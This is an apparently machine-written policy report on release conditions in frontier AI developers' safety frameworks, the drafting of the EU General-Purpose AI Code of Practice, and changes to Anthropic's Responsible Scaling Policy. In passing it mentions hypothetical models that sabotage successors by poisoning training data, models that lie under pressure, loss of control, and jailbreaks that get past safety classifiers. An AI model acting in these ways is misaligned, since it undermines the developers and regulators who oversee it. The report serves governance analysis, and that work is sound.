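# Conditions for releasing AI models in company safety frameworks, and their overlap with risk assessment duties

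## What a condition for release is and where it comes in a risk assessment

Companies that develop the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which explain how they will assess and limit the severe risks of those models. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve developers that had published a framework by December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most frameworks deal with the same few dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously.

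Frameworks govern release through conditions for proceeding, which are stated requirements that the developer must meet before it develops a model further, releases it or keeps it in use. Release here includes both external deployment, where outsiders get access to the model, and internal deployment, where only the developer's own staff and systems do. Some conditions apply to both, and some apply during training, because someone could steal a dangerous model before it is released.

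### From a risk to a decision

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power managed risks long before anyone did so for AI, and their work follows a common sequence. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) divides it into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. One of the paper's examples is a ransomware attack in which a criminal group of moderate means uses a model to collect email addresses, write malicious code and compose convincing messages, then extorts money from small firms.

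A developer worried about this would first write down the steps that lead from the model's abilities to the harm. It would then test the model on those steps, ideally using a version that rarely refuses, since a determined attacker may find a way round refusals. From the results, and from what it knows about criminals and their victims, it would estimate how many more attacks would succeed and how much they would cost. This is the inherent risk, meaning the risk without safeguards. The developer would then add safeguards by training the model to refuse such requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, restricting who may use it, and guarding the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft. Finally, it would estimate the risk that remains, which is called the residual risk.

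None of these steps settles whether to release the model, and a developer can carry them out carefully without having a rule for deciding. Two companies could both estimate a two per cent chance per year that a model contributes to an attack costing a billion dollars, yet disagree about whether that is tolerable. To decide, a developer needs an acceptance criterion, which is a rule about how much residual risk is tolerable, and a commitment to act on it. The condition for proceeding combines the two. If the residual risk meets the criterion, the developer may go ahead. If not, it adds safeguards and estimates the risk again, or it holds the model back.

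The standards that Ziosi and colleagues review place the criterion in the planning stage, before any testing. The order matters because a company that picks its criterion after seeing the results can pick one that the model already meets.

Other industries can put the criterion in numbers. The US Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturers, limits failures that would prevent an aircraft's continued safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. AI developers have no comparable limits. METR noted in March 2025 that there was no consensus on an acceptable level of risk from AI, and for the rarest and worst events there is hardly any accident record from which to calculate one.

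So most developers use capability thresholds as a stand-in for harm. These are levels of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards or a halt, such as the ability to help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. Ability is easier to test than harm, but it is only part of the risk. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a capability threshold usually leaves out context, such as who the likely attackers are, and that it is hard to say how strong a safeguard has to be without a concrete accident in mind.

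Tests can also miss some of a model's abilities, so a safety margin adds an allowance to the result. Anthropic's first policy (2023) set a size for this margin. The company would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the amount of computation used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in method. It aimed for the tests to give warning at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would reach the level of concern. Because this margin is larger than the fourfold gap between tests, a model should not go from "no warning" to "too dangerous" between two tests. Ziosi and colleagues find that frameworks often have no such margin.

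### How the conditions arose

The idea came from the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR. METR's definition, quoted in AISafety.info's *What are Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, already includes the condition: a developer should specify what level of capability its present protections can handle, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to keep deploying or scaling up until the protections improve.

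Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023. It committed to pausing the scaling of its models, or delaying their deployment, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the corresponding safety procedures. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a reply to the British government, Anthropic called this perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. It argued that if a developer cannot scale further until it has solved a safety problem, commercial pressure pushes it to solve the problem, and that if every leading developer adopts the same rule, they compete on safety too. This argument holds only as long as the developer expects to keep the rule when doing so becomes expensive.

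The UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* on 27 October 2023, days before the first international AI Safety Summit. It listed optional practices and had no legal force. The government suggested that developers commit in advance to take certain steps only with specific safeguards in place, and then reassess the remaining risk, since the safeguards agreed beforehand might turn out too weak. It also suggested that they prepare for a pause, for instance by warning customers that access might be reduced, that the company's board approve the policy, and that named individuals be accountable for key decisions.

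The British government advised developers to set thresholds so specific that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" whether a model had reached one. It also acknowledged that the science of testing was too young for any fixed set of tests to catch every risk, so developers should weigh unexpected findings and expert forecasts as well. Both points seem right, but they are hard to satisfy together, because outsiders can check a fixed test but have little against which to check the expert judgement that may catch dangers the test misses.

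At the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies turned the idea into a joint promise. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the French developer Mistral AI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. AGORA, a public archive of AI policy documents, holds the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company undertook to publish a safety framework, to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to develop and deploy further only if it assessed that the residual risk would stay below those thresholds. In the strictest commitment, the companies agree "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards can bring its risks under those limits.

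The commitment is firm about what happens if the risk is too high, but the company sets the threshold, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and judges whether the residual risk is below it. The commitment is also voluntary. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed at the same summit to develop shared risk thresholds for development and deployment. Almost two years later, Ziosi and colleagues found that each developer still applied thresholds in its own way.

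### Kinds of condition

The simplest condition for release is that a model's capability stays below a threshold. G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, presumes that its model is below the threshold if the model scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than another developer's model that evaluators have already found to be definitely below it. How well this condition works depends largely on how precisely the developer defines the threshold. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) collects complaints that thresholds are vague, including that reasonable observers could disagree about what "meaningfully improved assistance" with a weapon meant in OpenAI's first framework.

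Once a model has crossed a threshold, the company assesses whether its safeguards are sufficient. Amazon promises not to deploy such a model until it has found and added adequate safeguards, and it tests the model again with them on. For safeguards to count as sufficient under xAI's 2025 framework, the model had to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry.

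A developer may also argue that its model has little marginal risk, meaning that it adds little to the risk that exists anyway. Under the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, has minimal marginal risk if it only repeats what people can already do cheaply with other tools. This reasoning is sound for a single release but can fail over many, because developers choose different baselines (a human expert, their own last model, a competitor's model) and most of those baselines change over time. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the one before, every release passes while the total risk rises, which Ziosi and colleagues call a "boiling frog" dynamic. One remedy is to freeze the baseline, as OpenAI does when it compares a model's help with biological weapons to the tools available in 2021. Another, used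 in Anthropic's first policy, is to leave competitors' language models out of the baseline, so that a competitor's dangerous release cannot justify one by Anthropic.

Some frameworks let a company loosen its conditions in response to what others do. OpenAI's current framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. In 2023, Anthropic foresaw a narrower exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The argument for such a clause is that a developer's restraint protects nobody once an equally dangerous model is on the market. The objection is that if two developers have the same clause, either may weaken its safeguards once the other has done so.

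A condition for release can also be approval by a particular person or group. At OpenAI the chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. At Meta a leadership team can approve the release or ask for more tests or safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades frameworks against a list of criteria, gave Meta 75 per cent for its decision procedure and asked for more detail on who decides and when. Requiring approval makes someone responsible for the decision but does not by itself limit the risk they may accept.

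Finally, a developer can release a model in stages. Microsoft may first give a model with novel abilities to a group of trusted users and watch how they use it before general release. The British government had advised the same approach in 2023, with small and reversible deployments coming before large or irreversible ones. This lets a developer notice harm while it can still withdraw the model, which it cannot do if the weights are downloadable.

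### How many frameworks have a condition for halting

METR searched the twelve frameworks for commitments to stop. In the December 2025 version of its comparison, nine contain conditions for halting deployment and eight contain conditions for halting development. In March 2025 METR had counted eight and seven; xAI has since joined the first group and the chipmaker NVIDIA the second. The groups overlap only in part:

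| Conditions in the framework | Developers |
|---|---|
| Halting both deployment and development | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft |
| Halting deployment only | Amazon, Naver, xAI |
| Halting development only | Magic, NVIDIA |
| Neither | Cohere |

The count gives equal weight to very different promises. Microsoft commits to pause both development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate. G42 restricts deployment if the required deployment safeguards are missing, and pauses further development of the model's capabilities if the required security is missing. NVIDIA mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" but, in the passage METR quotes, doesn't specify what would trigger a pause. The OpenAI passages under the heading on halting deployment mostly describe who may object and who decides. Google DeepMind gives examples of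 when it would deem a risk acceptable, so readers have to infer when it would stop.

A precise condition can still be lenient. Besides its limit on biology and chemistry questions, xAI required a dishonesty rate below 50 per cent on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. Anyone with access to the model could check that condition, but a model that lied in 49 per cent of cases would meet it.

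The comparison is also a year old. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI have all issued new versions of their frameworks since, according to Zhu (2026), whose *Silent Revision* gathers the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks. Zhu traced individual commitments through twelve revisions, some older than METR's comparison, and found 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 75 per cent of these changes, the developer weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The exact share is uncertain because language models did much of the coding and no second person checked it independently, but weakening also predominated in a sample coded by two other models. The 75 per cent figure covers all kinds of commitments, not only those about release.

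## The European Code of Practice: how its conditions were drafted and what they now require

Companies can rewrite the conditions in their own frameworks, and several have. In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models also have legal duties under the AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to fulfil them. The first draft of the Code had a provision called "Conditions for proceeding". The final version has no provision of that name, but it has a more direct rule that a developer that signs the Code goes ahead with a model only if it has determined that the model's systemic risks are acceptable.

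### The duty in the AI Act

The Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with systemic risk. MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* summarises the Act's definition of systemic risk as a risk that has a significant impact on the EU market, because of a model's reach or its effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and that can spread at scale. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

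Article 55(1) gives the developers of such models four duties. They must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing; assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level; track and report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The article does not expressly require them to hold back a dangerous model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds the Act relatively vague on how developers should carry out these duties, and unclear on what assessing and mitigating systemic risks means in practice.

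A duty to hold a model back may still follow from the duty to mitigate. If a serious risk remains after a company has tried every safeguard it has, the only mitigation left is not to release the model. The Code's second draft uses similar reasoning, deriving its rules on release decisions from the duties to mitigate systemic risk and to provide cybersecurity. But the article does not specify how far a risk has to fall, so either the Code or the companies had to set that level.

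The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Hundreds of people from industry, universities and civil society took part, and the experts received 354 responses to a survey on the first draft and 336 on the second. In the second and third drafts, the experts added notes explaining what they had changed and why, so readers can follow most of the decisions about release.

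### The first draft: a limit with a way round it

Measure 14 of the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, November 2024) covered release decisions. Each signatory would set up a process for deciding whether to continue developing or deploying a model, describe the process in its framework, and base its decisions on a report about the model's risks and safeguards.

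Under Sub-Measure 14.1, "Conditions for not proceeding", the company would list the circumstances in which it would stop developing a model, decline to deploy it, withdraw it or delete it. These conditions concerned residual risk, meaning the risk that remained after the company had put its safeguards in place. Under Sub-Measure 14.2, "Conditions for proceeding", the company would describe how a model that met one of these conditions could still go ahead, for example if the company improved the safeguards or presented a cost-benefit analysis.

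Better safeguards lower the risk, whereas a company that relies on a cost-benefit analysis accepts the same risk because it judges the benefits to be worth it. Suppose a model gives more help with dangerous pathogens than the company's framework allows, but also speeds up vaccine research. Under 14.2, the company could have written its framework to permit release anyway, based on a sufficiently rigorous comparison of the risks and benefits.

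There is a reasonable case for such a rule, because a limit that ignores benefits will sometimes block a release that would have done more good than harm. But the developer is the one weighing benefits against harms, and it earns the revenue if the model is released, while much of the harm would fall on people who have never been its customers. Estimates of rare catastrophes are also so uncertain that a company could defend almost any answer. The drafters did ask for rigour in proportion to the severity of the risk, and Sub-Measure 13.5 required the company to include in its report any cost-benefit analysis it used to justify a deployment.

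Under Sub-Measure 14.3, the framework would state when external actors would give input on a decision or have to authorise it. The draft named the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, as one such actor. The wording left unclear whether companies had to involve anyone or only disclose whether they did.

Signatories would also have had to send the report to the AI Office before making the decision it related to (Sub-Measure 20.3), and to send the same version they used internally to decide (13.8). The AI Office would then have had the same evidence as the executives before they decided.

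### The second draft: the way round closes

The European Commission published the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, on 19 December 2024. The draft covered release decisions in Commitment 13 and renamed "Conditions for proceeding" to "Decision process for proceeding". It also removed the cost-benefit route, so a company that had decided not to proceed could change course only by adding appropriate safeguards and then, where necessary, assessing the model again to demonstrate that its risks stayed below an unacceptable level.

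The drafters did not explain why they removed the cost-benefit analysis, and they did not list its removal as one of the two major changes to this part of the Code. The rules on reports still encouraged signatories to consider a model's potential benefits when giving their reasons for deployment. A company could therefore mention benefits in support of a release, but under the decision process they could no longer justify exceeding the limit.

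The second draft also made the limit more specific. It required signatories to define risk tiers, the Code's counterpart to capability thresholds, for every systemic risk they identified. At least one tier had to be unacceptable, potentially in the absence of safeguards. Where possible, the tiers were to use a fixed scale that allowed comparison between companies.

One of the two changes the drafters explained was a fuller description of the decision process, which respondents had asked for. It now included staged deployment, meaning a company would describe whether and how it would release a model in steps, for example by trying a closed release before publishing the weights.

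The other change clarified that a company did not have to seek input or authorisation from outsiders and had only to disclose whether it did. The drafters noted that this matched the commitments companies had made in Seoul. The change also ruled out reading the Code as a licensing system in which a public authority approves each release.

The drafters also removed the rule that the report for the AI Office had to match the internal one. Some respondents had advised against the rule because it was onerous and would harm the way companies make decisions. For example, the drafters wrote, legal departments might insist on strict approval before staff could research systemic risks. The drafters instead required the report to contain a clear chain of reasoning from the evidence to the safety claims that justified deployment, and to state the conditions under which its conclusions would no longer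 hold.

The worry about lawyers is plausible. If staff know that a regulator will read whatever informs a decision, some of them will write less down, and a company is most likely to discover that its model is dangerous through candid internal research. But dropping the rule was a considerable loss, because a company can now base its decision on one document and write another for the AI Office, which may leave out doubts that the executives heard. The final Code partly makes up for this by requiring companies to describe in the report how they reached the decision, and to keep track of their key decisions so that they can show the AI Office evidence on request. However, the AI Office has to know what to ask for, and it will often be asking after the release.

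Küsters (2025), in *Next Steps in Addressing Systemic AI Risk*, called the second draft a significant improvement but still listed unclear deployment decisions among its problems.

### The third draft: one comparison instead of two procedures

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) merged two commitments on release into Commitment II.5, "Systemic risk acceptance determination". Previously, a company compared the model's risk with its risk tiers under one commitment and decided what to do under the other. The drafters said the merger streamlined the process, with the decision following from the comparison. They dropped the old name, "risk evaluation", because people might confuse it with model evaluation. They also cut repetition elsewhere in the safety section.

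The conditions moved into Measure II.1.2, which covers the contents of the framework. Under this measure, a company would set its acceptance criteria, describe the conditions under which it would not proceed, and lay out the steps for withdrawing a model and falling back on another. Hugging Face, which hosts many openly available models, welcomed the measure in its commentary *EU AI Act* because it made release decisions more transparent.

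In the third draft, the experts also loosened the rules on tiers and explained why. They made tiers compulsory only for a selected list of risks, because stakeholders had objected that tiers did not suit every risk. They dropped the fixed scale because it contradicted companies' freedom to define tiers in different ways. The two did conflict, but the drafters could have kept the scale and limited that freedom instead. Without a common scale, one company's third tier may be equivalent to another's second, so it is hard to tell which company has the stricter condition.

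The drafters offered two partial examples of what a tier might look like, without endorsing their content. In one, a model can fully automate cyberattacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, at no more than the cost of human experts. Before its model reached this tier, the company would need a very high level of security, which according to the example does not yet exist. In the other, a model sabotages its successors by poisoning their training data, and the company is supposed to keep its model from ever reaching the tier.

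The third draft had a separate measure on safety margins, which had to be "sufficiently wide" and, where possible, quantitative. The drafters called margins crucial but still a developing practice, so they also accepted qualitative ones, such as setting milestones conservatively. They also dropped the second draft's numerical performance indicators, such as the percentage of risks with an unacceptable tier. They removed several of these because a company could meet them without serving their purpose.

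In this version, signatories would use the comparison between risk and criteria "to inform the decision" about proceeding. This wording was weak because the comparison could inform the decision without settling it.

### How the final rule works

The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025), published on 10 July 2025, replaced that phrase with a plain condition. Under Measure 4.2, signatories "will only proceed" with developing a model, putting it on the market or using it if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Measure 4.1 governs how they determine this.

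In a hypothetical example of these steps, a company expects its next model to be good at hacking and divides the risk of cyber offence into three tiers. In the lowest tier, the model can help a beginner use known attack tools. In the middle tier, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems with little human help. In the highest tier, it can run whole campaigns on the scale of those run by states.

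The company writes these descriptions itself, but the tiers must be measurable and defined in terms of the model's capabilities. It may add other measures, such as risk estimates. At least one tier must lie above what the model can do. The framework must also describe the safeguards that each tier requires and estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached. Tiers are compulsory for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For other risks, the company may choose a different criterion if tiers are unsuitable.

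The company must then set an acceptance criterion. It has to describe how it will use the tiers to decide what is acceptable, and justify why this keeps the risk acceptable. For example, it might accept a model in the middle tier only if skilled testers, given a set amount of time, fail to get working attack code past the model's filters.

Then the company tests the model and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It may express the result in numbers, such as ranges for the percentage probability and the damage in euros, or in words, such as "moderate". This freedom is suitable while the science is still developing, but it is hard for an outsider to check whether a model meets a criterion that allows "moderate" risk.

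Suppose the tests place the model just below the middle tier. The company must then apply a safety margin that accounts for the chance that the model will improve after the assessment, that the tests missed some of its capabilities, and that attackers will get round the safeguards. So the company treats the model as if it had reached the middle tier. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but sets no size for it, whereas Anthropic's 2023 policy was more exact.

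The company then decides whether each risk, and the overall systemic risk, is acceptable. A model could therefore pass on each risk and still fail because the combined risk is too great, although the Code gives no method for combining them.

In this case the testers get past the filters, so the risk is not acceptable. The company must hold the model back or restrict it as necessary, perhaps by offering it only to vetted security firms. If the model were already on the market, the company might have to withdraw or recall it. The company must add safeguards and then repeat the whole sequence, starting with identifying risks. The same duties apply if it can reasonably foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable.

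### What the company has to report

Before putting the model on the market, the company writes a model report. In it, the company must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin, and explain how it made its decision and whether outside evaluators influenced that decision. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. If one of these occurs, for instance if someone publishes a reliable way to bypass the filters, the company has grounds to update the report. Stating these conditions seems one of the more useful requirements in the Code, because the company has to write down what would change its assessment before it has a released product to defend.

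Serious incidents, new tools for the model and better testing methods can also trigger an update. If the company makes a change to the model that requires an update, it must complete a full assessment before releasing that change. For its most capable models, it must send an updated report at least every six months unless an exception applies, for example because the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed. It does not have to repeat any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate.

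The first draft required companies to send the AI Office the report before the decision. Now they must give it access by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office believes a company is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, as long as the company sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. The AI Office may therefore not see the justification until the day of release. It does not approve the release, but the Commission's enforcement powers, which include recalls, have applied since August 2026.

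### What the final text leaves to the company

Measure 4.2 is the firmest wording of the condition in the four versions, but the company decides what "acceptable" means. Like the Seoul commitments, the Code sets no maximum probability of catastrophe and doesn't list abilities that a released model may not have. It goes further than the commitments by requiring the company to justify its criterion, keep its framework state of the art, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of confirming it.

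The final version drops some earlier requirements. The third draft required a company to name at least one unacceptable tier for each selected risk. The final version instead requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, and an account of how the company uses the tiers. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* praises the Code for making companies decide in advance which levels of capability would be unacceptable. That is evidently the purpose, and a company would struggle to justify its criterion without doing so, but the text no longer states this requirement explicitly.

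The third draft also required a company whose model was acceptable to consider whether the remaining risk warranted further safeguards. The final measures on release decisions omit this step, so a company that meets its criterion may go ahead. Staged release had its own measure in the second and third drafts but is now one item in a list of possible safeguards.

Benefits have not returned as a reason for exceeding the limit, but nothing in Measure 4.1 expressly prevents a company from considering them when it sets the limit. A company could argue that a somewhat higher risk is acceptable from a model with great medical value, though it would have to make that argument in its framework and show it to the AI Office.

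The rule is also weaker for models that stay inside the company. On its face it covers development and use as well as sale, but a company has to carry out the full assessment only before putting a model on the market and when certain later changes occur. During training it can rely on lighter tests at points it chooses, investigating further if the results warrant it. The model report is also due only before the model goes on the market. A company could therefore use a powerful model internally for months before it had to give the AI Office a report on it, though it would still be bound by its promise to keep the risks acceptable.

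The drafters annotated earlier versions of the Code but not the final text. They mention "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" in an accompanying statement, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, but do not connect these to particular provisions. When they narrowed the rules on forecasting in the third draft, they cited feedback that outcomes are harder to predict than capabilities, which may also explain why the final tiers are based on capabilities. They gave no similar indication of why the final text lacks an unacceptable tier.

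### Who has signed

Signing the Code is voluntary, and a company may sign the safety chapter without the chapters on transparency and copyright. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) reported that signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. It also reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

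In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety chapter. The Commission had named 28 companies in April, but none of the eight that are no longer listed is a leading developer of AI models.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. TechInformed reports that Meta considered it too restrictive and thought it set Europe "down the wrong path", while xAI criticised the chapters it rejected for "overreach". No Chinese company was a signatory in 2025 or in September 2026.

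The number of signatories is a poor measure of the condition's reach, because the safety chapter matters only to developers of models with systemic risk. The chairs and vice-chairs wrote the chapter assuming there would be about 5 to 15 such developers. They warned that the Act's computing threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years, and urged the Commission to keep the rules focused on the most advanced models. The twelve developers whose frameworks METR examined give a better idea of the condition's reach. Seven of them have signed the safety chapter: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. G42, Magic, Meta, Naver and NVIDIA have not.

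The Act still applies to companies that do not sign the Code. If Meta, which has not signed, offers a model with systemic risk in the EU, it must assess and mitigate that risk and show by other means that it has done so. But it has not committed to proceed only when the risk is acceptable, and Article 55(1) does not expressly require this. Signatories have made that commitment under Measure 4.2, but breaking it would not in itself breach the Act. A signatory that broke it would lose its simplest way to prove compliance, and the Commission would then have to establish that the company had failed in its duty to mitigate risk.

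## Anthropic: from a promise to pause to published risk reports

By signing the European Code, Anthropic promised to proceed with a model only if it finds the model's systemic risks acceptable. Its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, once contained a similar condition that applied everywhere. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped most of that condition. It now publishes regular reports on its models' risks, in which it explains why it is going ahead.

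### The condition in version 2.2

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), effective 14 May 2025, committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless it had safeguards that kept the risks below acceptable levels. The policy paired capability thresholds with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 was stricter than the ASL-2 safeguards Anthropic already used, and combined a deployment standard against misuse with a security standard against theft of the model's weights. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic had to pause development and deployment, as in 2023, if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

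From version 2.0 (October 2024), Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold, or else treat the model as having crossed it. It repeated the full assessment after each fourfold increase in effective compute, as before, or after six months of accumulated improvements to a trained model.

Version 2.0 also dropped the sixfold safety margin of the 2023 policy. Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that margin, and that it could not confidently predict margins with its techniques.

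Version 2.2 included two weapons thresholds, one for helping people with basic technical training and one for substantially helping a moderately resourced state's weapons programme. It included two more for AI research, one for automating an entry-level researcher's work and one for dramatically speeding up AI progress. Anthropic had defined ASL-3 in detail but left the levels above it largely blank, hoping to fill them in later. Its promise to pause was therefore fairly exact for the models of 2025 but vague for more dangerous future models.

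### The ASL-3 decision of May 2025

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had crossed the lower weapons threshold, but it could not rule this out as it had for earlier models. Under its own burden of proof, that was enough to require ASL-3 safeguards. The less capable Claude Sonnet 4 stayed under ASL-2.

Anthropic later explained why its tests could not settle such cases. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such studies finish.

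The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that screen users' requests and Claude's answers in real time and block content that could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic also monitors conversations afterwards, pays outsiders who find ways round the classifiers, and vets customers who want an exemption. Its plans for protecting the weights included planting fake weights as bait for intruders and requiring several people to authorise access.

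The decision is the best evidence that such a condition can work. Anthropic had settled in advance that doubt would count against the release, and it says the policy pushed it to develop the classifiers. But it could meet ASL-3 on its own and at what it calls reasonable cost, so it did not have to choose between keeping its promise and releasing the model.

It had also narrowed the security standard that same month. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised, but version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats it covered. Anthropic reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards) than through theft. That reasoning is sensible, but an outsider can hardly tell such a correction from a company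 weakening a standard it will soon have to meet.

### A threshold that depended on a staff survey

By early 2026 Anthropic was also struggling to rule out that its models could do an entry-level researcher's work. If a model crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have to identify the main risks of models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but conceded that ruling out this capability took "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

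Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR obtained the survey questions and describes them in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent.

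Five employees at first gave a higher answer. When Anthropic asked them to clarify, four changed their answer to "unlikely" and one never answered directly. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, but it based this conclusion on its own tests and on months of public use without any sign of the danger. It found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, partly because the survey could not distinguish a negligible risk from one just under 50 per cent.

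### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect two weeks after the decision on Opus 4.6. When announcing the policy, Anthropic argued that the thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than expected, which made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act when a model approached one. Meanwhile, political priorities had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth.

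Anthropic also doubted that a single company could meet the requirements at higher levels. It cited the research institute RAND, which describes security levels for model weights. The highest level, SL5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers, and RAND considers it "currently not possible".

The argument behind all this is that the total risk from all developers is what matters to society. If a careful company pauses while careless competitors continue, the competitors set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

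Anthropic considered keeping its promise to pause but defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it would always comply. It decided that this would undermine the intent of the policy, and openly withdrew the promise instead.

### What Anthropic does alone and what it recommends to others

Version 3.4 separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do:

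| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to all leading developers |
|---|---|---|
| Significant help for people with basic technical training in making known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Extend such protections to the likeliest routes and advise policymakers on detection | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near RAND's SL4 |
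| Models trusted so widely that they could commit sabotage with catastrophic results | Describe the models, the monitoring and the risk in Risk Reports | Make a strong argument that the models will not commit such sabotage |
| Automating research, or dramatically speeding it up, in fields such as AI or weapons | Research stronger security, log and analyse all critical AI development, test alignment and safeguards, and get outside review | Make a strong argument that neither state-backed users nor insiders, including the chief executive, could use the models for catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one themselves |

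The recommendations in the right-hand column come closest to the old condition, since a developer that could not make the argument would not meet them. Anthropic calls these recommendations its "north star" but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's own plan is firmest on known weapons, where the company says it will maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. Much of the rest comes from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated targets that it describes as public goals, "not hard commitments". These goals can still produce results. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic reports that in October 2026 it finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its biological weapons classifiers, almost three months early. It compared the system with outside participants in its bug bounty programme, but judged for itself whether it had met the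 goal.

### How a Risk Report carries the decision

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly deployed models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. The August 2026 report included an unreleased "Model 2", which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) described as more capable than Claude Mythos 5, the strongest model Anthropic had named.

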